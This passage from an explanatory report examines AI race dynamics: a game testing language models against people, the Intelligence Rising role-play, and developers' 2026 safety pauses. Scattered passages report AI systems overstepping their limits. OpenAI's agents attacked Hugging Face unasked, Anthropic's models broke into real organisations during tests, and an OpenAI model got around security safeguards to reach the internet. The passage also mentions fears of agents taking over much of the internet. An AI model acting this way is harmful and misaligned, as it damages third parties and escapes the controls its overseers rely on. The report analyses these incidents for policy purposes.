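Phu-Hoa Pham and eleven colleagues, including Domingos and Han, ran the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Four of the seven are small, cheap models sold under the names "nano" and "Flash-Lite", although the title of the paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, includes the word "frontier". In the main comparison, each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, spread across the three levels of risk.

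The researchers also sorted people into four groups by how they played, and matched each model's races to the nearest group. The last column shows the share of each model's races that matched the "cautious starters".

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Cautious starters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
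| People | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% |

At every level of risk, some people nearly always chose safe work and others nearly always chose unsafe work. Most models' rates of unsafe work stayed within a narrow range. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 12% to 15% of the time, whatever the maximum risk. Gemini 3 Flash always chose unsafe work when the maximum risk was 10%, and still did so 54% of the time when it was 90%.

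Claude Opus 5 switched almost completely from unsafe work at the lowest risk to safe work at the highest, matching the theory more closely than people did. It chose unsafe work 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it also worked safely when the risk was 60%. The theory predicts unsafe work at that level, but two copies of the model earn more if both work safely.

GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average but played differently. When Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, although it chose unsafe work less than half as often as they did.

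It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but not on the seven. The older model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. When the researchers presented the same rules through different stories, its share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. The seven models may have understood the game better.

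### More players, and models as stand-ins for people

In the theory, cutting corners becomes more attractive as more developers join a race. Pham and colleagues tested races of three, four and five players, but only with OpenAI's two small models.

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano: unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano: unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

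Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. This is an imperfect test of the theory because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and there were no matching two-player races.

A player's position again had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%). When the researchers told it to act as a bold risk-taker, it instead took more risk when it led (63%) than when it was last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

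The personality instructions had a far larger effect than anyone's place in the race. Among the models tested this way, changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's choice of gamble, by contrast, had predicted almost nothing. Telling a model to be bold pushes it directly towards unsafe work, so it doesn't reproduce how a bold person would weigh the same choice.

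These results are a reason for caution when using language models to simulate a race between companies or governments. A researcher could get a peaceful race or a reckless one by choosing a different model or rewriting one sentence of the prompt. Many runs of a single model are also more like one person playing repeatedly than a varied group of people, so they can make an outcome look more certain than it is. Simulations may still help researchers find faults in a game before they pay people to play it. They also show how a particular model behaves under particular instructions, though a model that makes few unsafe moves in this game is not necessarily safe to use.

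### Intelligence Rising

Role-play is less controlled than an experiment, but it lets players do things no payoff table lists. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe a game they had tried at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. At first, players could attempt almost anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars, and reports of an AGI. Sources' estimates of its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

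The game, called Intelligence Rising, later gained firmer rules. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team can take two actions it invents and divide its research capacity among AI projects, openly or in secret. Dice rolls determine many results, including whether the most advanced AI is safe.

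*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Organizers included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so. The paper describes the frequency of events in the games in words and gives no counts.

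| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | "almost always" |
| Governments raced by backing their companies | "most games" |
| Governments competed directly | "a large minority" |
| The side in second place attacked the leader | "quite a few games" |
| Actors agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly | "few games" |
| A team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety | never |

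Agreements were rare and fragile. After a treaty, the facilitator sometimes asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong research program chose to cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Teams also stole each other's AI models and research secrets in game after game. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn.

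Players who feared that a rival's AI would end their country's independence often turned to a cyberattack or a military strike, options that the moratorium model leaves out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often required a treaty guaranteeing each state's autonomy, no matter who built the AI first. Modelers can't use the games to estimate how likely such an attack is, but the games can draw their attention to the possibility.

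### How much the organisers shaped the results

Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each of these 43 games but did so for only 17. For the study, the three lead facilitators reread their own forms, listed what they remembered and sorted the lists together. A colleague who had not run any games led the discussion. All three facilitators had helped design Intelligence Rising and co-wrote the paper. They had also been swapping lessons for years, so they did not reach their shared conclusions independently.

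Some of the findings follow from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early, and the facilitators then observed that governments were slow. The designers also made American teams overcome extra obstacles to nationalise a company, such as opposition in Congress, and found that nationalisation was easier in China. These assumptions may be sensible, but the games can't confirm them.

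The players' backgrounds also matter. Nearly half the games took place in Britain, and most players were American or European. They tended to portray the Chinese government as steadier and more careful than the American one. That shows what these players believed about China, and the facilitators doubted that a confident portrayal was accurate.

Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions better than people who only tried to imagine them. Researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, which is not yet possible for a race to advanced AI.

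The refusal to delay is harder to attribute to the rules. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. Some teams had paused development earlier, often with better results, but none waited at the last step, even though many of the players already knew about the dangers. But players who deploy an unsafe AI lose only a game, and if they wait until the session is over, they may never find out how it ends. In the volunteers' race, nobody knew which round would be the last. A role-play in which players don't know when the game will end could show whether teams are more willing to wait when they expect it to continue.

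## What have developers and governments done under pressure?

In the Intelligence Rising games, no team delayed its most advanced AI over safety. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases over safety concerns, and both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. To tell which model of an AI race fits this conduct, we need to know whether each company's restraint depended on its rivals, whether rivals could verify it, and whether they responded by slowing down or speeding up. Both companies had already addressed some of these questions in their safety policies.

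### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

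A company in a stag hunt might write a rule like this, because it wants to be careful as long as its rivals are. The trigger is partly visible, since a release is public, but the rule doesn't cover a dangerous model that a rival uses only internally. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

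Under this rule, Anthropic's caution depends on how far ahead it is, as the leading team's does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when every team's capability is public. If every developer adopted the rule, at most one would have to consider pausing at any time, because only one can be well ahead of all the others.

The title of Transformer's article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was premature, because Anthropic paused some of its training within six months and delayed a model before the end of the year.

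### A letter, an attack and two pauses

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase that Amodei later used for his own proposal. The letter could not bind any company, but it could make racing harder for executives who need the respect of their researchers, and it could give each company some evidence that people at its rivals wanted to slow down. It is hard to say whether it had either effect, because the first pauses had a more obvious cause.

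That cause was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the same month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

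Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in mid-August to a caution period in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He said the comparison was imperfect, mainly because the AI companies had no formal agreement. Without one, a company that slows down risks being overtaken.

Each company had reasons to pause that did not depend on the other. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's September model, the cutoffs are hazards of 0.5 and 1. If an accident raises a firm's estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.8, the firm will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same. If the estimate rises to 1.2, the firm will slow down whatever it expects its rival to do. An outsider sees the same pause in both cases, so a pause after an accident is weak evidence of cooperation. OpenAI also resumed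 its largest run two weeks before Amodei proposed that companies coordinate, which suggests that it was not waiting for a promise from a rival.

The August pauses count against a strict reading of Tan's model, in which a limited disaster slows a race only if it leads to new rules. OpenAI slowed down without any new rule. Its conduct fits the version of the model in which an accident makes a developer less confident that its own system is safe, though the effect lasted only weeks. The evidence comes from the companies themselves, and rivals could not inspect OpenAI's computers in August to see which training had stopped.

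### Amodei's proposal and the answers to it

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

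Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause, such as the 2023 open letter, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he wanted done in that time, including alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

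The plan had three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei left the limits on speed to coordination among companies, and said some of that coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles.

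Anthropic therefore offered transparency without conditions, but attached conditions to restraint. Offering transparency first makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, where a firm that reveals its progress gives its rival a reason to keep pacing. But there was no agreed pace for the evaluators to check, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. A rival that saw Anthropic continue to train models could not tell whether Anthropic was keeping to the plan.

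Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis expressed support, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI too. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company matching a rival's step. OpenAI named its first assessors in November, and by the end of that month Anthropic had also begun working with evaluators. However, admitting evaluators is a small concession, so this case does not show whether rivals would match a step that slowed them down.

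Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the call for coordination. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. If he is right, the danger a company faces from its own systems is enough to make it careful without an agreement. That would put developers above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff. Meta's delay fits his view but doesn't show that every developer would do the same.

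### Releases during the pauses

Later in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

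Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, a newsletter issue from Thanksgiving week, mentions OpenAI's release of Astra 6.2, so OpenAI released a later version at most about two months after holding one back.

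OpenAI's pause did not stop its rivals from releasing models, but the releases can't show that rivals sped up to exploit the pause, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. A company prepares a model for months before launching it, so Anthropic could not have built Opus 5.5 in response to an incident at OpenAI that same week. Any speedup would show up first in decisions about training, which companies keep secret.

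GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been shelved because a model that doesn't stay within its instructions is harder to sell. A monopolist might have shelved it for the same reason.

### What the two governments agreed to

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown with a version of his slogan that whoever wins AI wins. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper had grounds for suspicion, because the plan asked China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept its controls on chip exports. Those controls make cooperation less attractive to China, which would remain short of chips.

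Both governments still took smaller steps within weeks. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could confirm that a company has the controls it promised, but the accord doesn't limit how fast any company develops AI, so rivals would learn little from an audit about whether they could safely slow down. As with Barrett's environmental treaties, many competitors can easily sign an agreement that requires so little.

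The US agreement with China concerned AI accidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that the two countries would hold talks by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and planned to discuss it at a summit on 18 and 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

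Neither side promised to restrain its development, so the models of pacing don't apply. The channel is more relevant to Root's model, in which a state may strike because it fears that its rival is about to. In the earlier example, a state loses 50 if it strikes first, 80 if its rival does, and 20 if neither does. If it thinks its rival will strike with probability p, it expects to lose 80p + 20(1 − p) by waiting. Suppose p is 20%, and then AI agents from the rival's country break into a power grid.

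| Situation | Chance of a strike, as the state sees it | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break-in | 20% | 32 | Wait |
| After an unexplained break-in | 60% | 56 | Strike |
| After a convincing explanation | 30% | 38 | Wait |

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, had this kind of misunderstanding in mind when he called a hotline a step in the right direction. But a call helps only if the other side believes the caller, and a state that had ordered the attack would also claim it was an accident. Stephen Wu, an investor, therefore asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

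### What an outside evaluator could see

On 5 November, METR, whose staff had been suggested as embedded evaluators, gave the public a rare look inside a leading developer, Anthropic. METR had interviewed Anthropic's employees and analysed internal data for about 11 weeks from mid-August, as Chan and Huamani describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that much of the speedup came from AI's help with the work, and they confidently ruled out growth in computing power for training as the cause.

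Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's rough estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR warned that the speedup might not extend to messier tasks, which are harder to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

METR's figures can't establish that Anthropic was hypocritical to speed up while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, because most of the year they cover came before his essay. The figures are still a reason why words alone wouldn't reassure a rival, and why Amodei thought verification was so important.

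Rivals could check little of METR's evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

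McCandlish's reason holds in most of the race models, since a rival that learned the methods could use them to race. But keeping the methods secret also means that rivals have to trust METR, which takes no payment for its work but receives access to AI models and free use of them from the companies it evaluates. An agreement on pace would require less disclosure, since METR would have to report only whether a company had kept to the limit.

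The only limit to compare the findings with was in Anthropic's own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the company appeared to have crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Outsiders could judge whether the threshold seemed to have been crossed, but Anthropic would decide what to do about it.

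### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to Lotz, Amodei stressed that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. The delay therefore differs from the pauses of August and September and is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will slow down before something goes wrong.

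UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a delay of at least six weeks to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. This plan is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's idea of pacing than to a fixed-length pause, because the next step waits for safety work to catch up. But Anthropic judges its own progress, and smaller research projects continued during the delay.

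Even if Anthropic halted completely for six weeks, it would still make more progress over the year than it would have at its old rate. If METR's central estimate is right, the other 46 weeks at double speed would bring about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate. At the bottom of METR's range, they would bring about 1.15 years' worth.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. As Freedom Bunker describes it, a newly trained model that advances the frontier must not be used for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that could be extended.

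| Waiting period | Days out of 84 when the newest model can help |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| 14 days | 70 |
| 60 days | 24 |
| 90 days | 0 |

Under a 90-day rule, Anthropic would always do its research with a model at least one generation old. The older models would still speed up the work, so the rule would slow the feedback from each model to the next without ending it. Under a 14-day rule, the effect is small. The rule is also unilateral, and a rival would need an evaluator inside Anthropic to know whether the company was following it.

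A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wrote that it was making important safety decisions, such as its September pause, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It had therefore paused without the assurance about others that cooperation in a stag hunt requires, which again suggests that its own danger was reason enough to pause.

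OpenAI suggested measuring the thresholds partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. A better model that gave each word 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI published its progress on this measure, although it considered the figures competitively sensitive.

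Companies can compare perplexity only if they measure it on the same text and split that text into words or word parts the same way. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how an agent will behave after further training, and the incidents of 2026 involved agents. Publishing perplexity figures could help rivals hold each other to an agreement on pace, but they had not made one.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay by proposing shared limits, but it did not match the delay. Google's latest model came out 12 days before the announcement, so its release was not a response. Anthropic's decision about whether to begin pretraining in January will be a better test of restraint. If it isn't satisfied with its safeguards and waits again while competitors release new models, it will have shown restraint that doesn't depend on theirs. If it is satisfied and begins on time, outsiders will find it hard to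 tell whether safety work or competition determined the date.

### Who gains from a slower race?

Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would protect the companies already leading. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that rules made for laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut out everyone else. He adds that Amodei explains at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would regulate it.

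Le Pogam's objection is strongest against requirements with a fixed cost. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion but 10% for one that earns $200 million. The waiting period, however, would hold back the leader and help its followers if "the frontier" means the best model in the industry. A company that is catching up doesn't advance that frontier, so it could use its new model at once.

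Amodei also holds two other positions that an incumbent trying to shield itself would normally oppose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from liability. These positions don't answer Le Pogam's worry about regulators, which applies to any rule that lets officials stop a company.

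Other critics suspect a financial motive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models is the best sales pitch. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. If investors like a slower and cheaper pace, a delay costs a company less than it seems to, and the company might choose it whatever its rivals did. The delay would then be weaker evidence of good faith, but it would be good news for safety, because companies with a financial reason to slow down would not need a treaty to make them do it.

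The objection about China is that pacing would give away the American lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their speed, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it, and four such delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead. But Späth's rubber-band dynamic implies that followers who learn from the leader's models slow down when the leader does, so the loss could be smaller.

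Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He relies mainly on chip controls. These could preserve a lead that gives American companies time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but they also increase the suspicion in Beijing that makes the last step of his plan difficult. The Chinese and American objections therefore call for opposite changes to the plan, since any concession that reassured China would look like a gift to the plan's American critics.

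*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its case for Anthropic on a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices in order to compete. When new employees join because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Altman's pledge on evaluators is consistent with this account, although public pressure after the attack on Hugging Face could explain the pledge equally well.

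Mowshowitz considers the practices at Anthropic's "top" still badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in a strategy that improves rivals' habits but also speeds up the race. He also doubts that new employees' reports are reliable, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can improve others' practices to some extent without leading. Anthropic could then slow down further and keep some of its influence, though he believes the leading company has the most.
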